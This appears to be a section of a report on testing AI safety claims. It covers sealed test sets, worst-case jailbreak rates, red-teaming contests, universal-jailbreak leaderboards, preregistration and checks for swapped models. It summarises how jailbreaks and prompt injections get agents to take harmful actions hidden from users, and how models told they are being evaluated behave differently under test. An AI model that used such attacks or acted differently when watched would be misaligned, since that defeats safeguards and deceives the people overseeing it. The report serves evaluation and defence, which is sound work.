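Developers can also register a prediction of how their own system will do. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes using such predictions to check whether a developer understands its model well enough to know how it will behave in new situations. In Chan's example, a regulator has to approve a model before its release:

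1. The developer submits the model and its own test results.
2. The regulator prepares new tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs.
3. It describes the tests to the developer, who cannot run them.
4. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each one.
5. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

If the predictions are little better than guesses, the regulator has less reason to trust the developer's other claims about the model. It could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer can predict better.

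The regulator needs to define guessing carefully. If a model passes 90 of 100 tests, a developer who predicts a pass every time will be right 90% of the time without understanding anything. Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. The regulator could also compare them with a simple rule, such as the no-change assumption that Williams and colleagues' forecasts failed to beat.

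Predicting rates before the test could also expose overfitting. Suppose a filter lets through 2% of the practice attacks, and its developer seals a prediction that it will let through 2% to 4% of the secret ones. If it lets through 9%, the developer overestimated the filter, even if 9% is low enough to pass.

A regulator that penalizes wrong predictions would want to punish developers most for underestimating danger, but developers could then protect themselves by always predicting the worst. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalizing developers who repeatedly overestimate danger.

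Chan also leaves open whether such predictions are worth the effort. If people are bad at predicting any model's results, comparing individual developers will reveal little, and a regulator might learn more by spending the time on additional tests.

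## Can a secret test stand in for an attacker who adapts?

A secret test can measure how often a defense fails against a stated kind of attack, but not how the defense will do against someone who keeps looking for an attack that works.

### The average and the worst case

Take a set of harmful requests and a set of attacks, where an attack is a way of wording or delivering a request. Let f(r, a) be 1 if attack a gets the system to comply with request r, and 0 if the system resists. A sealed set estimates an average over every combination:

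average-case rate = average of f(r, a) over all requests r and attacks a

A claim of robustness is about an attacker who picks the best attack for each request:

worst-case rate = average over all requests r of the highest f(r, a) for that request

The worst-case rate is never lower than the average-case rate, and it can be far higher. This invented example has ten requests and 45 attacks. The table counts every combination, so it contains no sampling error.

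| Requests | Combinations | Successes | Average-case rate | Worst-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine requests, each with one attack that works | 405 | 9 | 2.2% | 100% |
| One request with no attack that works | 45 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All ten | 450 | 9 | 2% | 90% |

An evaluator who drew a bigger sealed sample from these combinations would only measure the 2% more precisely.

The risk would be greater if all nine successes came from a single attack, because anyone who found that attack could use it on nine of the ten requests. Researchers use the term "universal jailbreak" for an attack that works on most or all of a set of requests. The average would still be 2%, because the other 44 attacks would fail every time.

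Nasr and colleagues argue that robustness should be judged by the worst case, against the strongest possible attacker. Nobody can measure that directly, because nobody can list every attack, but each new successful attack can raise the known minimum for how bad the worst case is.

### Trying again and adjusting

An attacker with no special skill can still keep trying. If each independent try succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

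1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, and a recent contest suggests how much that matters. In November 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack a range of models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which succeeded. If every message had had the same independent chance of success, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent an average of more than 1,200 messages each, but only 26% of participants ever succeeded.

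Many of the others may have sent only a few messages or picked the hardest models, but skill probably explains part of the difference. A model that fails on 1% of attempts overall may almost never fail against beginners but fail repeatedly against a few experts.

Skilled attackers also learn from each failure. The AILuminate paper by Ghosh and colleagues includes a pilot study by the company PRISM Eval, whose software adjusted its prompts to get past a particular model. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Repetition alone would not have produced this increase, since five independent tries at 8% each would succeed at least once only 34% of the time.

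The paper calls this analysis preliminary, and the company was still developing the tool it describes. But a second finding supports the same conclusion. Techniques that worked against one of the three systems compared were often less effective against another. A fixed list of attacks for every model will therefore include many that miss a given model's weak points, which lowers the average. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that measuring resistance to jailbreaks may require tests that adjust to each model, unlike AILuminate's own fixed prompts.

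### Holding out whole families of attacks

Developers usually make a holdout by randomly splitting one collection of attacks, so a defense trains on attacks much like those in the test. Evaluators can make the test harder by holding out an entire family of attacks, such as all those from one source or all those that use one technique.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared ordinary holdouts with tests on unfamiliar collections of prompts, using detectors that read a language model's internal signals to flag malicious prompts. The data included about 105,000 prompts from 18 collections, and roughly half the prompts were malicious. Fomin scored each detector by how often it rated a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. On an ordinary holdout, one detector got 99.7% of these pairs right. When Fomin held out each collection in turn for testing, the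 detector got 91.2% right, so errors rose from about 1 pair in 330 to 1 in 11. Detectors built on four different models all did worse on unfamiliar collections, by 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

The detectors had partly learned to recognize where a prompt came from. Six of the collections were entirely malicious and five were entirely harmless, so knowing the source often gave away the answer. A separate program could identify a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. This shortcut explains only part of the gap, because 12.5 points remained when Fomin looked only at collections with a real mix of malicious and harmless prompts.

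Some defenses pass this kind of test easily. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) introduces a detector for attacks that make a model reveal its hidden standing instructions. In tests that held out each of four attack families in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the held-out family and raised no false alarms.

That is an excellent result, but there are reasons to be careful with it. All four families have the same goal, so they may have a lot in common. The harmless prompts for training and testing came from one pool, so the detector could have learned to recognize those and flag everything else. Testing it on harmless prompts from a new source would help check this. Four families are also a small sample. If half of all families could beat the detector, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that none of four chosen at random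 did.

How new a held-out jailbreak family is depends on what else is in the training data. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), a detector did almost perfectly on three held-out types of jailbreak that closely resembled training examples. Its performance fell most on the type that was least like the others. Developers who define the families themselves could make sure that every held-out family resembles one in the training data, so a preregistered plan should also fix the definitions.

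A good score on this test is evidence that a defense can handle some kinds of attack it was not trained on. But the attacks are static, and Fomin does not present the method as a test of worst-case attackers.

### Freezing the defense first

To test a defense against adaptive attacks, a developer can freeze the complete system, commit to it, and then let attackers work on it within a stated budget of time, attempts or money. If the developer keeps patching the system during the test, nobody will have had much time to attack the final version.

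Anthropic ran a test like this in February 2025 on filters that screen users' messages to its model Claude and the model's replies. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) first reports a static test with 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them.

Anthropic then opened the filtered model to the public for a week and left the filters unchanged. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over an estimated 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

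If the contest had ended after five days, Anthropic could truthfully have said that nobody had beaten the system. An evaluator should therefore set the contest's length in advance and report the attackers' effort along with the result. The incentives should also stay fixed. Anthropic announced its first cash prizes on the third day, which may have brought in more effort near the end.

An earlier contest shows how little a clean result may mean. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. If each had the same chance of finding one as the participants in the later contest, 1 in 339, the chance that all 183 would fail is about 58%. This is only a rough guide, because the two contests used different systems and questions, and the earlier participants spent more time each. Still, all 183 could have failed even if the prototype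 was no stronger than the later version.

Anthropic points out that its public contest was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Outside a contest, the company could also update its filters and watch for people who repeatedly set them off. But real attackers don't have to finish within a week, and they have no reason to tell the company what they find.

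A test of this kind supports a claim about how much effort one particular system withstood, such as five days of attacks by a few hundred motivated people with a given kind of feedback. The claim no longer applies once the developer changes the system.

### Public contests and bounties

Public contests can put many models under attack at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week prompt injection contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 leading models across 41 scenarios. The organizers concealed the models' names. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model take a specific harmful action and keep the user from noticing it in the final answer. Participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5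 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For each model, successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. They would probably have found more in a longer contest. But the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so some later successes may be slight variations on earlier ones.

The success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the response, and ask for a verdict only if it seemed promising. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions that were judged, so contest organizers should say in advance which rate they will report.

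Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would. That is reasonable for attackers with similar skill and patience. For more determined attackers, the results are a lower bound, because they include only the weaknesses that 464 people found in three weeks.

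Contest results are hard to compare over time. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) ran a contest with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants received feedback in real time, as they did in the later contest with 13 models. The three contests had similar success rates of 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%, but the models, tasks and participants all changed, so the rates don't measure how much models improved.

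Contests can also supply fresh attacks for fixed tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyze the 13-model contest, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks into a benchmark and published only a small part of it. But they also gave the participating developers the attacks on their own models, so for those developers, much of the benchmark is now a practice set.

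Gray Swan paid $171,800 in prizes for the spring 2025 contest, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a prize fund of $300,000 for the relaunched version.

A bounty pays for successful attacks and may stay open indefinitely. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Participants must be approved and sign a confidentiality agreement. The announcement gives no results. If a company says only that nobody has claimed its reward, outsiders cannot tell whether the defense is strong or hardly anyone tried. They would need to know how many people took part and how long they worked.

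The rules must also define success beforehand. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and the company denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Published criteria and an outside judge would make such a dispute easier to settle.

### What a fixed test can still show

The results of a contest depend on who enters, but with a fixed test, an evaluator can give every model the same attacks under the same conditions and repeat the test cheaply after each release. Gray Swan's private test of safeguards against chemical misuse covers 54 models, about twice as many as its November contest.

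A poor score on a fixed test is also strong evidence of weakness. If a system fails against 20% of a list of attacks, an attacker who can choose from that list will succeed at least that often.

The research organization FAR.AI launched the AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents it as a comparison of four leading models under identical conditions. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started from 67 known techniques, which an attacker can combine in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced attacker had put together. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

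| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues estimate that someone with their tools could find a universal jailbreak by random search for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those prices, random search is enough to show that the safeguards were weak, and no adaptive attack is needed.

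The expert did not tailor the combinations to any model, so both sets of attacks were static, but the expert's combinations still had a success rate 12 times as high as the random ones on one model and 26 times as high on the other. An average-case rate therefore means little unless the evaluator reports how the attacks were chosen. For the two models that failed, both searches found largely the same weakest areas, which suggests that a random test, which takes little effort, can show developers where to look first.

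The zeros are harder to interpret. Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would be 300,000 working combinations out of 100 million. The automated grader may also have missed some successes, since it missed 24% of the real ones in a check against human judgments. Timm and colleagues say that passing their standard does not guarantee security, but failing it shows that a developer lacks defenses that other companies already use. They left out attacks that adjust to a live target, mainly because of the cost, and claim to measure only a minimal level of resistance to static attacks.

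## How would a safety evaluation combine these practices?

An outside evaluator can seal half of its test prompts, register its analysis, run the sealed test once on a system the developer has committed to, and then let attackers try to break that same system. Suppose a developer claims its chatbot has an attack success rate of at most 2%. The evaluator could check the claim in seven steps.

| Step | What the developer holds | What the evaluator holds | What the step guards against |
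|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | The chatbot | The written claim | Stretching a narrow result afterwards |
| 2. Split the prompts | The practice set | Both sets | Contamination and picking the best variant |
| 3. Register the analysis | The definition of a successful attack | The full plan and the grader | Late choices of grader, metric or exclusions |
| 4. Commit | The frozen system and the test's hash | The test and the system's hash | Undisclosed changes by either side |
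| 5. Run once | The frozen system, but no scores | All the responses and both scores | Adaptive overfitting |
| 6. Attack the system | The frozen system | A record of every attempt | Relying on static attacks |
| 7. Report | The results and the successful attacks | The same, plus the sealed prompts | Selective reporting |

### Stating the claim

A 2% rate means little unless the developer says what it is a percentage of. In this example, the claim covers single English messages from people with no special skill who ask for any of ten kinds of harmful help. Each prompt gets one attempt, and an attack succeeds if the response would help someone cause the harm.

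The developer also has to defend these limits. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should publish and justify the assumptions behind a safety claim and let outside experts review them. For existing models they list three assumptions: the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, the test tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous ones, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities. Their paper is about tests of dangerous abilities, but a test of attacks needs similar assumptions. If this developer can't explain why it tested only single messages, for instance, a good result is no reason to trust the chatbot in longer conversations.

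### Preparing the test

The evaluator writes 2,000 prompts that fit the claim, groups near-copies together, and randomly splits the groups into a practice set and a sealed set of 1,000 prompts each. The developer receives only the practice set and may use it however it likes.

The evaluator then files a plan with a registry that keeps it private until the test is over. The plan names the grader, says how to treat garbled responses, and fixes how to read the sealed score:

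- With 12 or fewer successful attacks, the result supports the claim. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 2% would do this well less than 5% of the time.
- With 29 or more, the result contradicts the claim. The same chatbot would do this badly less than 5% of the time.
- Anything in between is inconclusive.

These rules make it hard for a developer to pass when its claim is only just true. A chatbot with a true rate of 1% has about a 79% chance of passing, but one with a true rate of 1.5% has only about a 27% chance. With 5,000 sealed prompts and an equally strict cut-off, the 1.5% chatbot would pass more than 80% of the time. The evaluator should do this calculation before writing the prompts, because a test that is too small will probably be inconclusive.

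Both sides then commit, the developer to the complete system and the evaluator to the sealed prompts, the grader and the plan.

### Reading the two scores

The evaluator runs both sets once on the frozen system with the same grader. Unless the test runs in a secure enclave, this sends the sealed prompts to the developer's servers, so the evaluator needs the developer's promise not to store them.

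Suppose 20 of the 1,000 practice prompts succeed and 40 of the 1,000 sealed ones do. The gap is 2 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0076, or about 0.8 points.

If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so the practice score very probably makes the chatbot look safer than it is. The size of the inflation is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

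The gap does not show how the inflation arose. The developer may have trained on the practice prompts, adjusted a filter until it blocked them, or picked the best of many variants. The rules allowed all of this, so the gap is not evidence of cheating. A difference in difficulty between the two sets of prompts is an unlikely cause because the evaluator shuffled them, but a grader tuned on practice responses could also produce a gap.

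Only the sealed score is used to judge whether the claim is true. Forty successes is far above the limit of 29, and a chatbot with a true rate of 2% would reach 40 only about once in 20,000 tests. The interval for the true rate runs from about 2.9% to 5.4%, so the claim is almost certainly false for attacks of this kind. Even the practice score would not have supported the claim, because 20 successes is in the inconclusive range.

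A chatbot can be overfit and still meet its claim. If there were 2 successes in the practice set and 12 in the sealed set, the gap would again be hard to explain by chance, but the claim would pass. If there were 40 in each set, the claim would fail even though there was no gap.

These calculations assume the prompts are independent. If each set consisted of 500 pairs of near-copies that always gave the same result, the standard error of the gap would rise to about 1.1 points. A 2-point gap could then plausibly be chance, but the sealed score would still contradict the claim.

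If the developer fixes the chatbot and returns for a retest, it has to commit to the new version, and the retest uses part of the query budget.

### Attacking the frozen system

Next, the evaluator gives 30 paid attackers two weeks with the same system. The evaluator sets the rules beforehand, and the developer does not patch the system.

Suppose on the ninth day, one attacker finds a wording that works for 60% of the harmful requests in the practice set. The evaluator should report the 60% next to the 4% and not average them, because the 4% is the success rate for unskilled people who try once and the 60% is what one skilled person achieved in nine days.

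### Reporting deviations

Suppose the server cut off 15 of the sealed responses, the plan did not cover this, and the grader marked all 15 as safe. The evaluator should disclose this and report the attack success rate both ways. The rate is 4% if all 15 are counted as safe and 5.5% if they are counted as successful attacks, so the conclusion does not change.

In its 2024 guidelines for testing dangerous abilities, METR, a research nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, says that evaluators may not lower a model's score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat, because a lower score would make the model look less dangerous. The equivalent rule here is that exclusions may never lower the attack success rate.

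The evaluator publishes the plan and a list of every commitment with the results.

### What official guidance asks for

Most existing guidance recommends holding back some data, although not always from the developer. METR has evaluators improve their prompts and tools on development tasks, then score the model on separate test tasks. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks may be "an indication that the elicitation has been overfit to the dev set tasks". This is the same as comparing practice scores with sealed scores, but without a statistical test. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it described its recommendations as reasoned guesses.

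In its 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise says, "Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set during tuning." This rule applies to evaluators but does not stop a developer from training on the items, which often come from public benchmarks. According to the guidance, keeping questions or answers private reduces that risk.

Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, comes closer to a sealed test. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators never release a benchmark in full. They can then use the unreleased part as a control for contamination and as "at least one uncontaminated measurement". How much to withhold is still under debate, but ISED thinks it must be a large share because developers can use released items to generate similar training data.

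The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet some of their legal duties. The Code's rules on severe risks, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require evaluations to have internal validity, meaning that their results are accurate in the test setting. They list "preventing use of test data in training" as one way to show this, but don't strictly require it. The Code is stricter about outside tests, whose inputs or outputs developers may not store or analyze without the evaluators' express permission.

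Advance plans get less attention, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute prepares them. Before it receives a model, the institute writes and approves the methods, the scoring, the rules for adjusting prompts, and a draft report with the "headline statements to be expected". It leaves the final prompts and settings open, because staff can tune them only once they have the model.

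The Institute calls this preregistration, but its stated aims are to agree on what the report will look like, save work during the test and leave time for quality checks. These aims do not include preventing analysts from changing the analysis after seeing the results. The Institute approves the plan internally, with some input from outside advisors, and does not describe a public record that outsiders could compare with the final report.

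The international network uses almost the same definition in its glossary and says there that preregistration "is considered best practice". Its step-by-step instructions for evaluators include defining in advance what they are measuring and why, but not registering an analysis. METR's procedure has no registration step either.

Under the EU Code, developers must write down how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, normally with measurable risk levels, and approve that document at least two weeks before release. This makes it harder to move a threshold after a bad result. But the Code's appendix on model evaluations does not require a registered analysis, so a developer could keep the threshold and change the grader.

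In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests and invited comments until 31 March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It does not mention held-out data or advance plans. NIST's separate AITE program does test models on data they have not seen, but its first three tasks concern images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, not attacks.

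Much of this guidance would not apply to the hypothetical evaluation. The international network's guidance excludes adversarial testing, including automated tests of refusals. The EU Code does cover such testing, and requires developers to test their safeguards under attack, for instance with jailbreaks, and to draw out a model's abilities with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it.

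### Time and money

The EU Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. The hypothetical evaluation just fits this period if the evaluator prepares the prompts and plan before the model arrives, then spends one week on the sealed run, two on the attacks and one on the report. If the chatbot fails, the developer patches it and the evaluator repeats everything, testing takes eight weeks, not counting the time to make the patch.

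As a release date approaches, both sides may be tempted to repeat only the quick automated tests. The AI Security Institute estimates that these take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, while its most thorough tests, which use expert attackers, can take several weeks. An evaluator who skips the attacks should limit the conclusion to static prompts.

The Institute has also considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy" model, an earlier version similar to the one the company will release. This would ease the deadline pressure, but the final system would no longer match the developer's commitment. A short sealed test on the final version could reveal a large change in attack success rate, though probably not a small one.

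The main expenses are prompt writers, human graders and attackers. Prize money alone can be considerable, as in Anthropic's and Gray Swan's contests. Hashing is nearly free, and writing a plan mostly takes staff time that a careful evaluator would spend anyway. The international network does not say which practices evaluators with little money should put first, but skipping registration or hashing would save them little.

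An evaluator has a reason to please a developer that pays it. The EU Code requires outside evaluations unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. The evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, but the definition does not specify whether an ordinary fee counts as dependence. A single payment may be harmless, but an evaluator that earns most of its income from one company could lose that income by publishing a bad result.

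AVERI avoided this problem by taking no payment from Google, and government institutes can use public money. A regulator could also collect fees from all developers and assign the evaluators itself. A developer that pays the evaluator directly could pay in full before the test so that the fee does not depend on the score, but the evaluator would still hope for future contracts. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which lets readers judge the conflict but does not remove it.

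Registration and commitments would not stop a biased evaluator from writing easy prompts, so outsiders should be able to inspect a random sample.

### Ten well-chosen items

A shorter test would cost less and expose fewer sealed prompts. In August 2026, two researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two independent colleagues reported that about ten items can be enough for some safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used responses from up to 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Their method comes from human exams and estimates the chance that a model gives the desired response to an item:

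chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's level on whatever the benchmark measures, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 2, the chance is 50% when the model's level equals the item's difficulty and 88% when it is one unit higher.

An item is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of passing it. Such an item gives about 2.4 times as much information as one with the same discrimination parameter a that the model has an 88% chance of passing. The test therefore starts with a rough estimate of the model's level, gives the model the most informative item for that level, updates the estimate and repeats.

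Ten items chosen this way estimated the full scores on three benchmarks with 18–34% less error than ten random items. They also ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks, with 97–99% fewer items. The advantage shrank as the tests grew, and with 50 items, random selection estimated scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also found that choosing items to suit each model works on safety benchmarks.

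Ten items would not settle the 2% claim. Even a fixed test of 25 well-chosen items estimated scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark with a typical error of about 5 percentage points, more than twice the rate the developer claims. Short tests are better suited to ranking models or checking versions during development, where an error of a few points matters less.

The method also assumes that items that were hard for earlier models will be hard for a new one. A developer could easily break that assumption by training on the most informative items, since there are so few of them. Evaluators should keep those items sealed, even if the rest of the benchmark is public.

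### Checking for a changed model

An evaluator who has only API access, and so can't hash a model's weights, can check whether the company has swapped the model since the test by comparing its responses with earlier ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested two ways to do this, both with more than ten items.

One option is to re-estimate the model's level with 40 items from a benchmark. A 40-item test could distinguish the two models in 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs among 134 models, on at least one of the eight benchmarks. The models in each of the other 41 pairs had similar levels but still gave different results on at least 284 items.

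The second method uses those individual differences. The researchers sent 500 chosen items to 16 model services, matched the responses to earlier records, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The remaining two services appeared to be running the same model, and the method rightly did not tell them apart.

A match shows that a service behaves like the earlier model, not that it has the same weights. The researchers also did not test the method on a model trained to evade it. In the invented evaluation, the company might recognize the practice prompts and route them to the old version, and reusing the sealed prompts would expose them again. The evaluator could instead record the frozen system's responses to a separate reserve set, then send the service a few of those prompts at a time from ordinary customer accounts.

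Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also looked for models that behave differently during a test. They told models to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated, either on every item or only on some. When the caution was selective, the models failed easy items but passed hard ones, and a check for such odd patterns flagged at least 80% of the runs, with false alarms on 10% of normal models. The check flagged only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout. Comparing the model's level with its earlier record caught 84% of these runs, but a new chatbot may have no earlier record.
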